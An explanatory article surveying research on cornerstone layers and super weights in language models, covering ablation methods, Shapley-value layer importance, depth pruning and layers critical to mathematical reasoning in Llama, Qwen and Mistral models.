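# Cornerstone layers and super weights: single components whose removal collapses a language model

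## Layers, weights and what it means to remove one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its output depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights, which sit in a stack of several dozen layers of nearly identical design. Most of these parts can be removed one at a time with little effect, but in 2024 two research groups described exceptions. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) removed parts of Meta's Llama 3 models one by one. Removing almost any part lowered accuracy by a percentage point or two, but removing one of a few parts near the start of the stack reduced the model to roughly random guessing. They named these parts cornerstone layers. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues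 (2024) set just one of Llama-7B's about seven billion weights to zero, and the model produced gibberish. They call such a weight a super weight.

### The residual stream and what feeds it

The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, its embedding, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. Everything after that adds to the vector. Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, and each of the two on its own is a sublayer. Llama 2 7B, for instance, has 32 layers and so 64 sublayers. (Zhang and colleagues call each sublayer a layer, so their "FFN 1" is the feed-forward sublayer of layer 1, counting from 0.)

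Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream, and their description of it is just a sum:

stream = embedding + output of first sublayer + output of second sublayer + …

A channel is one coordinate of the stream. Sublayers only add to the stream, so whatever a sublayer adds to a channel stays there until a later one adds the opposite amount.

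Most current models normalize the stream before passing it to each sublayer, an arrangement known as pre-norm. In the Llama family, this step divides the vector by its length, then multiplies it by the square root of the number of channels (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*). In a toy stream of four channels, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has length 2, and the square root of 4 is also 2, so the vector comes through unchanged. But (1000, 1, 1, 1) comes out as about (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002). The small channels still hold the same values in the stream, but the next sublayer receives them at a five-hundredth of their size. A single very large channel therefore changes the values that every later sublayer receives from all the other channels.

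The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. It consists of several parallel heads, each of which computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. For each token, a head takes the dot product of the token's query with its own key and with the key of every earlier token, which gives one score per key. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. The weights always add up to one, so they can't all be zero. In many heads, most of the weight goes to the first token regardless of its meaning, which makes that token an attention sink.

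The feed-forward sublayer treats each token separately. For a normalized input h it computes

W_down(SiLU(W_gate h) × W_up h)

where the W's are weight matrices and × multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gate and up matrices each turn h into a longer list, typically three or four times as long. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly as they were and pushes large negative ones to about zero. The entries of the multiplied list are the sublayer's units, or neurons. W_down, the down-projection, then converts them back into channels.

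Each weight in the down-projection connects one unit to one channel. The model multiplies the unit's value by the weight and adds the product to that channel's sum. Every super weight that Yu and colleagues list is in a down-projection. This makes the finding more surprising, if anything, because a channel's sum has thousands of terms (11,008 in Llama-7B), and one weight could matter only if its term dominated the sum.

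### Why a model can run with a part missing

A sublayer adds its output to the stream, so the stream also has a route around the sublayer, called the skip connection. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) examines the consequences in image-recognition networks. A block with a skip connection turns x into x + f(x). Data can go through f or around it, so three blocks in a row contain 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output, and n blocks contain 2ⁿ. Deleting a block leaves half of the paths intact. A network without skip connections has only one path, so any deletion breaks it.

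They then tested deletion on a trained network of 54 such blocks and on a 15-layer VGG, an older design without skip connections. Removing any layer from the VGG reduced its performance to chance, while removing most blocks from the other network made no noticeable difference. Removing one of the few blocks that shrink the image had a modest effect.

Language models behave much the same way. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats the deletion test on a transformer and finds that deleting any layer but the first raises error almost imperceptibly. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original predictions, but changing the first layer was again catastrophic.

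Counting paths doesn't explain that exception. If only the number of paths mattered, deleting layer 0 would do as much harm as deleting layer 20, since either deletion halves that number. But every surviving path still runs through sublayers that training fitted to a particular kind of input, and deleting a layer at the bottom of the stack changes the input to everything above it.

### Ways of removing a component

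Ablation means removing a component to see what the model loses. The simplest way to ablate a whole sublayer is to skip it, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that the stream stays x instead of becoming x + f(x). This is the same as setting the sublayer's output to zero. Smaller targets offer more choices. Zeroing one weight deletes one term from one sum. Zeroing a channel of the stream is a far bigger intervention than it sounds, because it erases whatever all the earlier sublayers put there.

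The choice of zero affects the result, though. The appendix of *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation replaces the output with its average and so removes only the varying part. A component whose output hardly changes from one text to the next can therefore look vital under zero ablation and nearly irrelevant under mean ablation.

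Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can damage a model. In deletion, the model loses information about its input. In what they call spoofing, the replacement value is misleading, or clashes with what the rest of the network computes and puts later parts into states that never came up in training. To keep spoofing small, they search for the constant that damages the model least. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, so any extra damage from using zero or the mean must be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, with sentences that require the model to name the right one of two people. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean, so most of the damage from zeroing a typical component on that task was spoofing.

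In larger and newer models, the choice between zero and mean ablation often matters less. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy drops from the two methods across seven model families. The drops correlate at 0.988 or higher in five families, including Llama and Mistral, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The likely reason is that the units' average values in those five families lie within about a ten-thousandth of zero, so both methods insert almost the same number. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar drops of 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation for the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for grade-school arithmetic problems. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, reran their zero-ablation experiments with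 means and reached the same conclusions. *Thinking Sparks!* is a counterexample. Mean-ablating either the heads it links to reasoning or a comparison set lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so mean ablation did not distinguish the two groups.

None of these comparisons settles the matter for cornerstone layers and super weights, where different removal methods are least likely to agree. Super weights give rise to massive activations, which are enormous values at a few tokens. According to Sun and colleagues, these values barely vary with the text, so their average is far from zero. Replacing activations with a separate mean for each position would leave a massive activation at the first token almost unchanged, while using one mean over all positions would shrink it and spread part of its value to tokens that never had it. Skipping or zeroing one of these components does destroy the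 model, but we can't infer from this how much information the component carries about any given text.

### Perplexity, accuracy and chance

Perplexity is one of two measurements that recur in this research. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the words that actually come next. For example, if a model gives four successive tokens of real text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 1.04, and the exponential of that is 2.83. Loosely, the model was as unsure as if it were picking among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. If the last probability were 0.001 instead, the perplexity would rise to 11.2, so a few very bad guesses can dominate the figure.

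A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 would have a perplexity of 32,000. Llama-7B has a perplexity of 5.67 on a standard set of Wikipedia text, which rises to 1,211 when its super weight is removed. At that level the model is useless for writing, but it still predicts tokens much better than uniform guessing, which ignores how common each token is.

The other measurement is zero-shot accuracy, the share of test questions a model gets right with no solved examples in the prompt. Most of these tests are multiple choice, so random guessing scores 25% with four options and 50% with two. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option, given the question, and counts the option with the highest total as the model's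 choice, without the model writing an answer. The options can be full answer texts or the letters A to D. With full texts, every extra token lowers the total, so this method can favour the shortest option. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the common remedy of dividing the total by the option's length.

This is why a collapsed model can keep some of its accuracy. If it gives the right option a probability of one in a billion and each wrong option one in two billion, the question is still scored as correct. But to write a sentence, the model has to repeatedly rank a sensible token at or near the top of tens of thousands of candidates, and each mistake becomes part of the text it continues from.

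When Yu and colleagues removed Llama-7B's super weight, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5% on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage without options to choose from. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical sense, it fell from 78.7% to 59.9%. Guessing earns 50% on PIQA, so the model kept only about a third of its above-chance accuracy, although its raw score was still three quarters of the original. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge it scored 19.8%, which is below chance. This can happen because a damaged model's preferences among the options can be systematically wrong. The average over all seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Yu and colleagues describe this as guessing, which is close, though guessing would average about 29% on these tasks.

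### Outlier channels in BERT and larger models

The idea that a tiny part of a language model might be indispensable predates both 2024 papers. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found such a part in BERT, Google's 2018 model for filling in masked words. BERT normalizes after each addition, using a learned scaling factor and a learned shift for every channel. They looked for channels where both numbers lay at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, channels 308 and 381. Setting the scale and shift of both to zero in all 12 layers changes 48 of the model's 110 million numbers. This raised the model's loss (the average negative log-probability, before exponentiating) from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing 48 numbers in RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Disabling the same number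 of randomly chosen channels barely changed the loss, which was 2.31 for BERT and 2.00 for RoBERTa.

Disabling the channels with the 24 largest shifts, wherever in BERT they occurred, raised the loss only to 3.42, so the damage seems to depend on the outliers occupying the same position in layer after layer, not just on their size. Fine-tuning after the removal repaired most of the damage. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling the two channels in a BERT already fine-tuned to judge sentence similarity lowered its score by 44.1 points, compared with 1.6 points when they disabled the channels before fine-tuning.

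GPT-2, the one model in the study built like today's chatbots, was less affected. Disabling one channel raised its loss from 3.0 to 3.2, and it took six together to multiply its perplexity by more than 300. That test was also much coarser, because each channel accounts for about 185,000 of GPT-2's weights. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues later replicated the BERT result in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* and found that the size of the outlier values correlates with how often a token occurs in the training data.

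Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found something similar at larger scale while trying to store models in 8-bit numbers, a form of compression called quantization. They examined models of up to 13 billion parameters and counted a channel as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 or more in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, they found about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six channels.

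Zeroing the outlier channels, of which there were at most seven, raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random channels raised it by 0.1%. Zeroing the outlier channels also reduced the largest softmax weight in attention from about 40% to about 20% on average. These outliers are milder than massive activations but far more widespread, appearing at about three quarters of all token positions at that scale. Because the experiment zeroed the channels throughout the network, it did not show which component had produced the outliers.

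## Cornerstone layers: the layers a model cannot lose

If two sublayers do the same job, removing either one alone changes little, so testing them one at a time makes both look useless. Zhang and colleagues therefore started with the Shapley value, which measures a sublayer's contribution in combination with others, and used single removals as a second test.

### Shapley values for sublayers

Lloyd Shapley proposed the measure in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In this case the members, or players, are the attention and feed-forward sublayers, and the earnings are the model's accuracy on a task. The Shapley value of player i is

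φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of players and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. |S| is the number of players in S, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model that keeps only the sublayers in S. The second bracket is therefore the accuracy that i adds to S. The factorials in the first bracket give each set a weight. If we add the players one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the accuracy that i adds on average, over all possible orders.

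Take an invented model with three layers, A, B and C, and test it on questions with four options, where guessing scores 25%.

| Layers kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 25% |
| A | 40% |
| B | 25% |
| C | 25% |
| A and B | 70% |
| A and C | 70% |
| B and C | 25% |
| A, B and C | 70% |

With three players, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty or has two members, and 1/6 when it has one. For layer A this gives

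φ_A = ⅓(40 − 25) + ⅙(70 − 25) + ⅙(70 − 25) + ⅓(70 − 25) = 5 + 7.5 + 7.5 + 15 = 35

Layer B adds something only when A is present and C is not, so φ_B = ⅙(70 − 40) = 5. The same goes for C. The three values add up to 45, the full model's lead over guessing. Because the values always add up to this lead, we can express each as a share of it: 78% for A and 11% each for B and C.

Removing A alone lowers the score by 45 points. Removing B or C alone has no effect, because each can replace the other, but removing both lowers the score by 30 points. Single removals therefore give B and C no credit, while the Shapley value counts their joint effect.

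### Two shortcuts and their bias

An exact calculation requires testing every possible set of sublayers. Llama 3 8B has 64 sublayers, which makes 2⁶⁴ sets, or about 18 quintillion. Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of tests in two ways. Early truncation skips sets with many sublayers missing, on the grounds that such a model already performs at chance and one more sublayer makes no difference. They never removed more than four sublayers at once. Neighbourhood sampling removes only adjacent sublayers, on the assumption that a sublayer interacts most with the ones next to it. With both shortcuts, their formula gives 248 tests for a model of 64 sublayers.

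They acknowledge that early truncation makes the values too large because it leaves many near-zero terms out of the average. They maintain that the sublayers still rank in the correct order, but they list bias from the sampling as a limitation of the study.

The shares may shift too, as they do in the invented model. If we only remove layers individually, A gets 45 and the other two get zero, so A's share rises from 78% to 100%. The order stays the same, but the layers that back each other up lose their credit. In a real model, the same could happen to sublayers whose backups are outside the group of four.

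Later work can be used to check the assumption about neighbours. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) split four models into groups of two layers and removed every combination of up to six groups (up to four in the largest model), producing about 53,000 pruned models. When a model can spare either of two nearby groups individually, removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. This extra damage shrinks by about two thirds for every 3 to 6 layers of distance, depending on the model, and is close to zero beyond about 10 layers. Neighbours therefore do interact most, but interactions extend beyond the roughly two layers that four adjacent sublayers span.

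### Three models and six tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each layer has eight feed-forward sublayers, called experts, instead of one, and uses only some of them for each token. The six tasks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA (all science questions), PIQA (everyday physics), and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

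In the table below, MoE is Mixtral's equivalent of a feed-forward sublayer (FFN). The last two columns give the mean accuracy loss, in percentage points, after removing a single sublayer.

| Model | Cornerstone sublayers | Top three's share of Shapley value | Loss per cornerstone | Loss per other sublayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | attention 0, FFN 0, FFN 1 | 29.1% | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | attention 0, FFN 0, FFN 3 | 37.0% | 36.7 | 0.9 |
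| Mixtral 8x7B | attention 0, MoE 0, MoE 1 or 3 | 37.5% | 23.5 | 1.3 |

The uncertainty about Mixtral arises because Zhang and colleagues list MoE 1 in their table but MoE 3 in their text. The sentence that names MoE 3 also mistakenly calls the model Llama 3 70B.

If all sublayers contributed equally, any three would hold 4.7% of the total in the two 32-layer models and 1.9% in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. The actual shares are about six, eight and twenty times as large. Guessing scores 37.5% on average across the six tasks, so even a perfect model could lose only 62.5 points by falling to chance. A mean loss of about 30 points is therefore most of what a model of this kind could lose. Among the other sublayers, the average loss ranged from 0.4 points (Llama 3 8B on WinoGrande, Mixtral on OpenBookQA) to 2.8 points (Llama 3 8B on BoolQ).

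Zhang and colleagues suggest that importance becomes more concentrated as models grow, but the evidence is thin because they have only one pair of models from the same family. Of the models they tested, Mixtral has the largest share of Shapley value in its top three sublayers, yet removing one of them does the least damage, and the model stayed above chance on five of the six tasks. They suspect that spreading the work over experts keeps the model from relying too heavily on any single sublayer. Mixtral also differs from Llama 3 in its training, however, so this one model can't confirm that explanation. Individual experts can also be critical, as "Groups of neurons and experts that fail together" describes.

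The Shapley values and the single removals pick out the same sublayers, but this agreement adds limited support because the two measures overlap. The Shapley estimates come from removing one to four sublayers at a time, so a sublayer whose removal collapses the model was bound to score highly on both.

Zhang and colleagues offer two hypotheses to explain the results, which they present as testable. The first is that cornerstone sublayers process the initial embeddings and produce the foundation on which every later sublayer works. The second is that the remaining sublayers work together and have overlapping functions, so each one matters little alone. They did not test what the cornerstones compute or how sublayers combine their information, nor did they try to repair a model after a removal. All six tasks let the model choose between given answers, so the study doesn't measure how well the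 damaged models write.

### A special function, or unfamiliar input?

An alternative to the first hypothesis is that the model may collapse because removing layer 0 gives the later layers input unlike any they received in training. The collapse would then show how sensitive those layers are to unfamiliar input, but little about what layer 0 does.

Depth pruning removes whole layers to make a model smaller and faster. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) argue that removing a layer does little harm if it adds little to the residual stream, because the next layer still receives nearly the same input. The more the layer adds, the larger the mismatch. Removing an early layer also affects more of the later layers than removing a late one does. On this account, the earliest layers should be the hardest to remove even if they have no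 special function.

A result from Lad and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Swapping the first two layers was as catastrophic as deleting the first, although a swap removes no weights and only gives each layer the wrong input. In the Pythia models, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer run in parallel, so the first feed-forward sublayer receives only the current token. Lad and colleagues therefore regard the first layer as an "extension of the embedding". They think deleting it does damage in both ways, by depriving later layers of information about the immediate context and by giving them unfamiliar inputs.

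Detokenization is the best-known candidate for a special function of early layers. Tokenizers often split words and names into pieces, and early layers seem to put them back together. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reviews the evidence, including a finding that models build a single representation of a name such as "Beats Music" in their early layers. It also shows that parts of the process can be seen in the weights without running the model. Lad and colleagues found that early attention heads concentrate on the previous five tokens. In one Pythia model, a head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece.

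This evidence suggests that early layers reassemble words, but not that losing this function causes the collapse. Pythia models tolerate the loss of layer 2, which contains that head. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* also notes that Veit and colleagues had already found the first layer to be exceptionally important in image-recognition networks, where word reassembly cannot be the reason.

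One way to tell the explanations apart is to repair a model after removing a layer. If unfamiliar input is the problem, correcting the input should help. Removing a layer changes the overall size of the vectors that reach the next one, so *Prune&Comp* (2025) multiplies them by a single number to compensate. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) makes a more flexible correction, inserting a fitted linear map at each cut to bring the next layer's input closer to what it received before.

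Su and colleagues used a similar repair called ReplaceMe. It takes the output of the last feed-forward sublayer before the cut and fits a linear map that brings the stream as close as possible to what the missing layers would have produced. It then folds the map into that sublayer's down-projection, so the repair adds no new weights. They removed 12 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the combination that worked best without repair. Perplexity rose from 13.7 to 84.2, and the repair brought it down to 44.1. A linear map can therefore correct a good part of the damage from losing ordinary layers.

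This method can't be applied to layer 0, the case that matters most, because the map has to sit in a layer before the cut. Su and colleagues also limited their exhaustive search with repair to groups that the model could spare individually. Even a successful repair would be ambiguous, because a linear map can reproduce some of the missing layer's computation as well as make the input resemble what the layer after the cut normally receives.

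The closest thing to a test is an unplanned one in their results for Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 64 layers. ReplaceMe normally removes the block of layers whose input and output point in the most similar directions, which in this model was an early block. Even after the repair, removing 16 layers raised perplexity from 10.1 to 28.7 and lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 72.8% to 42.2%, where guessing would score 35%. The repaired model could still predict text fairly well but had lost most of its ability to answer questions. Layer 0 presumably stayed in place, because the map that replaces the removed layers has to be stored in a layer before them. Three quarters of this model's layers use a different form of attention from Llama's, so the result may not carry over.

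A cleaner experiment would replace layer 0's output at each position with its average output for that token. Later layers would then receive fairly familiar input that carried no information about context, and any remaining damage would come from the lost computation. Until someone runs a test like this, the collapse after removing layer 0 is only weak evidence that the layer has a special function.

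The third cornerstone of Llama 3 70B, FFN 3, comes after three complete layers, so it doesn't process raw embeddings. If unfamiliar input were the only cause of the collapse, removing FFN 1 or FFN 2 should do at least as much damage, but neither is a cornerstone. FFN 3 must contribute something particular, likely a massive activation, because these later cornerstones seem to match the step-up blocks discussed in "How one weight reaches every later layer".

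### How the first and last layers fare in depth pruning

Depth pruning removes many layers at once, so it shows more broadly which layers a model can work without. Gromov and colleagues tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. For every block of n adjacent layers, they measured the angle between the residual stream entering the block and the one leaving it, at the last token of a text. They removed the block with the smallest angle, then "healed" the model with a small amount of fine-tuning.

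The smallest angles were nearly always among the deeper layers. On MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge in 57 subjects, accuracy held steady at first as layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to chance. This happened once 45 to 55% of the layers were gone in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. Performance on mathematical problems declined from the first removal onwards, as discussed in "Layers that matter for reasoning but not for fluency".

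They also tried removing the deepest layers except the last one. This did badly without healing, but with healing it nearly matched the more careful method. They take this as evidence that the fine-tuning repairs the mismatch where the layers were removed and teaches the model little new.

Two years later, *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, ICLR 2026) brought Shapley values to depth pruning. It counts each whole layer as one player and avoids both of Zhang and colleagues' shortcuts. For a 32-layer model, Ding and colleagues measured the change in perplexity for 8,000 random combinations that kept between 18 and 30 layers, adjacent or not. They then trained a very small neural network to predict the result for any combination and used its predictions to estimate the Shapley values. The procedure takes about half an hour on one GPU. The predictions are good for combinations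 like those in training (R², the share of variance explained, is about 0.94) but poor when far more layers are missing (0.25 in the most extreme test).

The table shows the perplexity of Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text after pruning without healing. ShortGPT and SLEB are earlier methods. ShortGPT removes the layers that change the stream's direction least, much as Gromov and colleagues do. SLEB repeatedly removes the layer whose loss raises perplexity least.

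| Layers removed | ShortGPT | SLEB | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23.9 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| 6 | 84.6 | 33.6 | 25.4 |
| 9 | 2,550 | 63.8 | 45.3 |
| 12 | 15,139 | 126.9 | 304.5 |

ShortGPT removes only layers from 18 to 29. The other two methods remove layers from across the middle and late parts of the model, which gives much better perplexity but worse results on knowledge questions. With nine layers removed from Llama 2 7B, ShortGPT's version scored 38.1% on MMLU, while Ding and colleagues' version scored 27.3%, close to chance. The intact model scored 41.8%.

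Su and colleagues found the same trade-off in newer models. When they chose which layers to remove by perplexity on Wikipedia text, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B lost middle layers and scored 24 to 28% on MMLU. When they instead removed the deepest quarter of the layers, the two models scored 67.1% and 68.4%. So the claim that a model hardly needs its deeper layers holds only for some tests.

The best choice of layers to remove also depends on whether the model is repaired. When Su and colleagues removed four or more groups without repair, removing the best single block gave a perplexity 18 to 588% higher than removing the best scattered set. With a linear repair, the best choice was a single block, or a block and one separate run of layers. This may partly explain why removing a single block worked so well for Gromov and colleagues, who healed their models afterwards.

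In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) found that the calibration settings, including the text used for testing, affect which layers get removed far more than the search algorithm does. Most of this variation seems to be in the middle layers. Ding and colleagues report that the importance rankings of middle layers change a lot when they remove other layers, while those of early and late layers stay fairly stable.

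The layers a model cannot lose are usually among the earliest. In the main comparison by Ding and colleagues, none of the four layer-removal methods removed any of layers 0 to 6 from four models of the Llama family. Su and colleagues call a two-layer group critical if removing it alone more than doubles perplexity. They found that 3 of the 16 groups in Llama 3.1 8B are critical, as are 3 of 20 in Qwen3-14B, 5 of 17 in Gemma 3 4B and 4 of 14 in Qwen3-1.7B. The critical groups are usually the first ones, and every best combination without repair kept all of the critical groups.

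Few of these protected layers are cornerstones, though, because doubling perplexity is much milder than reducing a model to guessing. In one side experiment, Ding and colleagues used a cruder version of their method, which removed layer 3 of Llama 2 7B along with eight others. Perplexity reached 60, clearly worse than the 24.6 from their usual choice of nine layers, but the model did not collapse. In Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, the first six layers their method removed included layers 3, 4 and 5.

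Removing many layers can also collapse a model, even if none of them is a cornerstone whose loss would be enough by itself. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, tracked the layer at which a model begins to favour the right option in a multiple-choice question. In Llama 3 8B this is layer 18. Removing layers above that point did little harm, but the model failed once pruning went far enough below it. Removing layer 17 alone left an average accuracy of 68.7% over seven tasks, compared with 75.9% for layer 19. Fine-tuning partly restored a model that had lost 37.5% of its layers, but not one that had lost 40.6%.

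The last layer is the other layer that pruning methods keep. Gromov and colleagues found that blocks containing it usually change the residual stream more than almost any other blocks, and concluded that pruning should never remove it. None of the four methods in Ding and colleagues' main comparison removed it from a Llama-family model. Lad and colleagues found that swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in Pythia models, although GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same.

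Yet Zhang and colleagues don't count either of the last layer's sublayers as a cornerstone. The difference probably comes from what each study measured. Lad and colleagues found that the final layers contain the most neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens, which suggests that these layers make the last adjustments to the prediction. Skipping those adjustments can ruin the next-token predictions and still leave the right option ranked first, whereas removing layer 0 ruins both the predictions and the ranking.

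## Layers that matter for reasoning but not for fluency

Removing a cornerstone layer makes a model fail at nearly everything, so its failure at mathematics isn't evidence that the layer has a specific role in mathematics. But in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) found a few later layers whose removal ruins a model's answers to word problems but leaves its English largely intact.

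One question asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The intact Qwen-2.5-7B calculates a rate of 0.4 pages a minute, divides 120 by 0.4 to get 300 minutes, and answers 5 hours. Without layer 23, it sets out the same steps in clear English but calculates 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 and 2,400 ÷ 60 as 30, and answers 30 hours. Llama 3.1 8B without layer 15 also sets out the right steps but calculates 20 ÷ 8 as 4 and 480 ÷ 60 as 96.

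### Word problems and trivia

Nepal and colleagues removed one layer at a time by setting all its weights to zero, then tested the models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500 (competition problems) and TriviaQA (factual questions). The models wrote free-form answers on all three tests. On the two math tests, they wrote out their steps first (a chain of thought), but only the final answer counted.

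The layers that mattered most for mathematics were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 60 to 80%, in some cases to near chance. On TriviaQA, the largest drop from removing any layer was 10 to 30%. Both sublayers contributed to the drop in mathematics accuracy in Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15. In Llama's layer 18, almost all of it came from the feed-forward sublayer. By contrast, removing layer 1 from Qwen or either of the first two layers from Llama left the models unable to write coherent text.

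Nepal and colleagues tested four versions of each model: the pre-trained base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one trained to imitate the answers of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 (distillation), and one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. The same layers were critical in all four, at every difficulty level of MATH500. They conclude that pre-training determines which layers matter for mathematics and that later training refines what is already there. The evidence covers two model families of similar size. "Do the findings hold across model families?" considers whether super weights also stay in place.

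*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, repeated the experiment by removing single layers from the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models and from a third family's Mistral 7B. Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and a programming test. These layers differed between families and sometimes between the two tests. The models still summarized articles about as well as before, except when a removal made their text repetitive in general.

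Near the sharp drops in Qwen's and Llama's test scores, the text was hardly more repetitive than usual. When layer 24 was removed from Mistral, the model rambled after giving a valid answer, but its test scores did not fall. Fluency and problem-solving can therefore each fail without the other, although no single model in the study clearly showed both patterns.

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports a cruder result from Falcon-H1, a model that combines attention with another mechanism for carrying information along the text. Removing all the attention components from the middle third of the model reduced its GSM8K score from 40% to zero.

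### Ranking an answer and writing one

Mathematics tests usually require the model to write its answer, while most knowledge tests let it choose from a list. Comparing the two therefore changes both the task and the scoring method. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of the scoring method.

Researchers removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in three ways. Two methods used the probability the model assigned to fixed text, and the third had the model write until it reached an answer. With the probability methods, nearly all the damage came from removing the earliest layers. With the third, removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially. The questions and the removed layers were the same, so the difference must come from the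 scoring.

They then ran other tasks, scoring most of them with one method. In the table, HellaSwag is a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, MathQA is a multiple-choice mathematics test, and key-value retrieval is the task of finding the value stored with a given key.

| Task | Model | Scoring | Largest drop (points) | Where removal does most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
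| HellaSwag | Llama 3.1 8B | ranking | 30 | early layers |
| Key-value retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B | ranking | 80 | first few layers |
| MathQA | Llama 3.1 8B | ranking | 6 | early layers, with some loss in the middle |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | writing | 60 or more | early and middle layers |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | writing | over 50 | layers such as 6, 23 and 35 |

MathQA and GSM8K both test mathematics, but removing the most damaging single layer lowered Llama's score by 6 points on MathQA and by at least 60 on GSM8K. Anyone who used only MathQA would conclude that no layer matters much for mathematics. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the scoring method, because the questions also differ and a multiple-choice score like MathQA's normally stops falling at the level of guessing.

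Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones, but their results for Qwen3-8B do not fit this division neatly. Layer 6 is early, and layer 35 is the last layer, which makes the final adjustments to every prediction, so removing it could spoil any kind of written answer. They report that removing certain single attention heads in layer 35 lowered the GSM8K score by about 60 points, but they did not check whether the model could still write ordinary text.

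*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example of the scoring effect. Removing eight feed-forward sublayers from Mistral 7B lowered its MMLU score only from 62.1% to 59.1%, but its GSM8K score fell from 48.4% to zero. Its score also fell from 27.9% to 2.0% on NQ-Open, where the model writes short answers to factual questions. Much of the GSM8K drop therefore had to do with writing rather than reasoning. Nepal and colleagues' contrast separates the two more convincingly because their factual questions also required written answers, although the researchers accepted any response that contained the right name.

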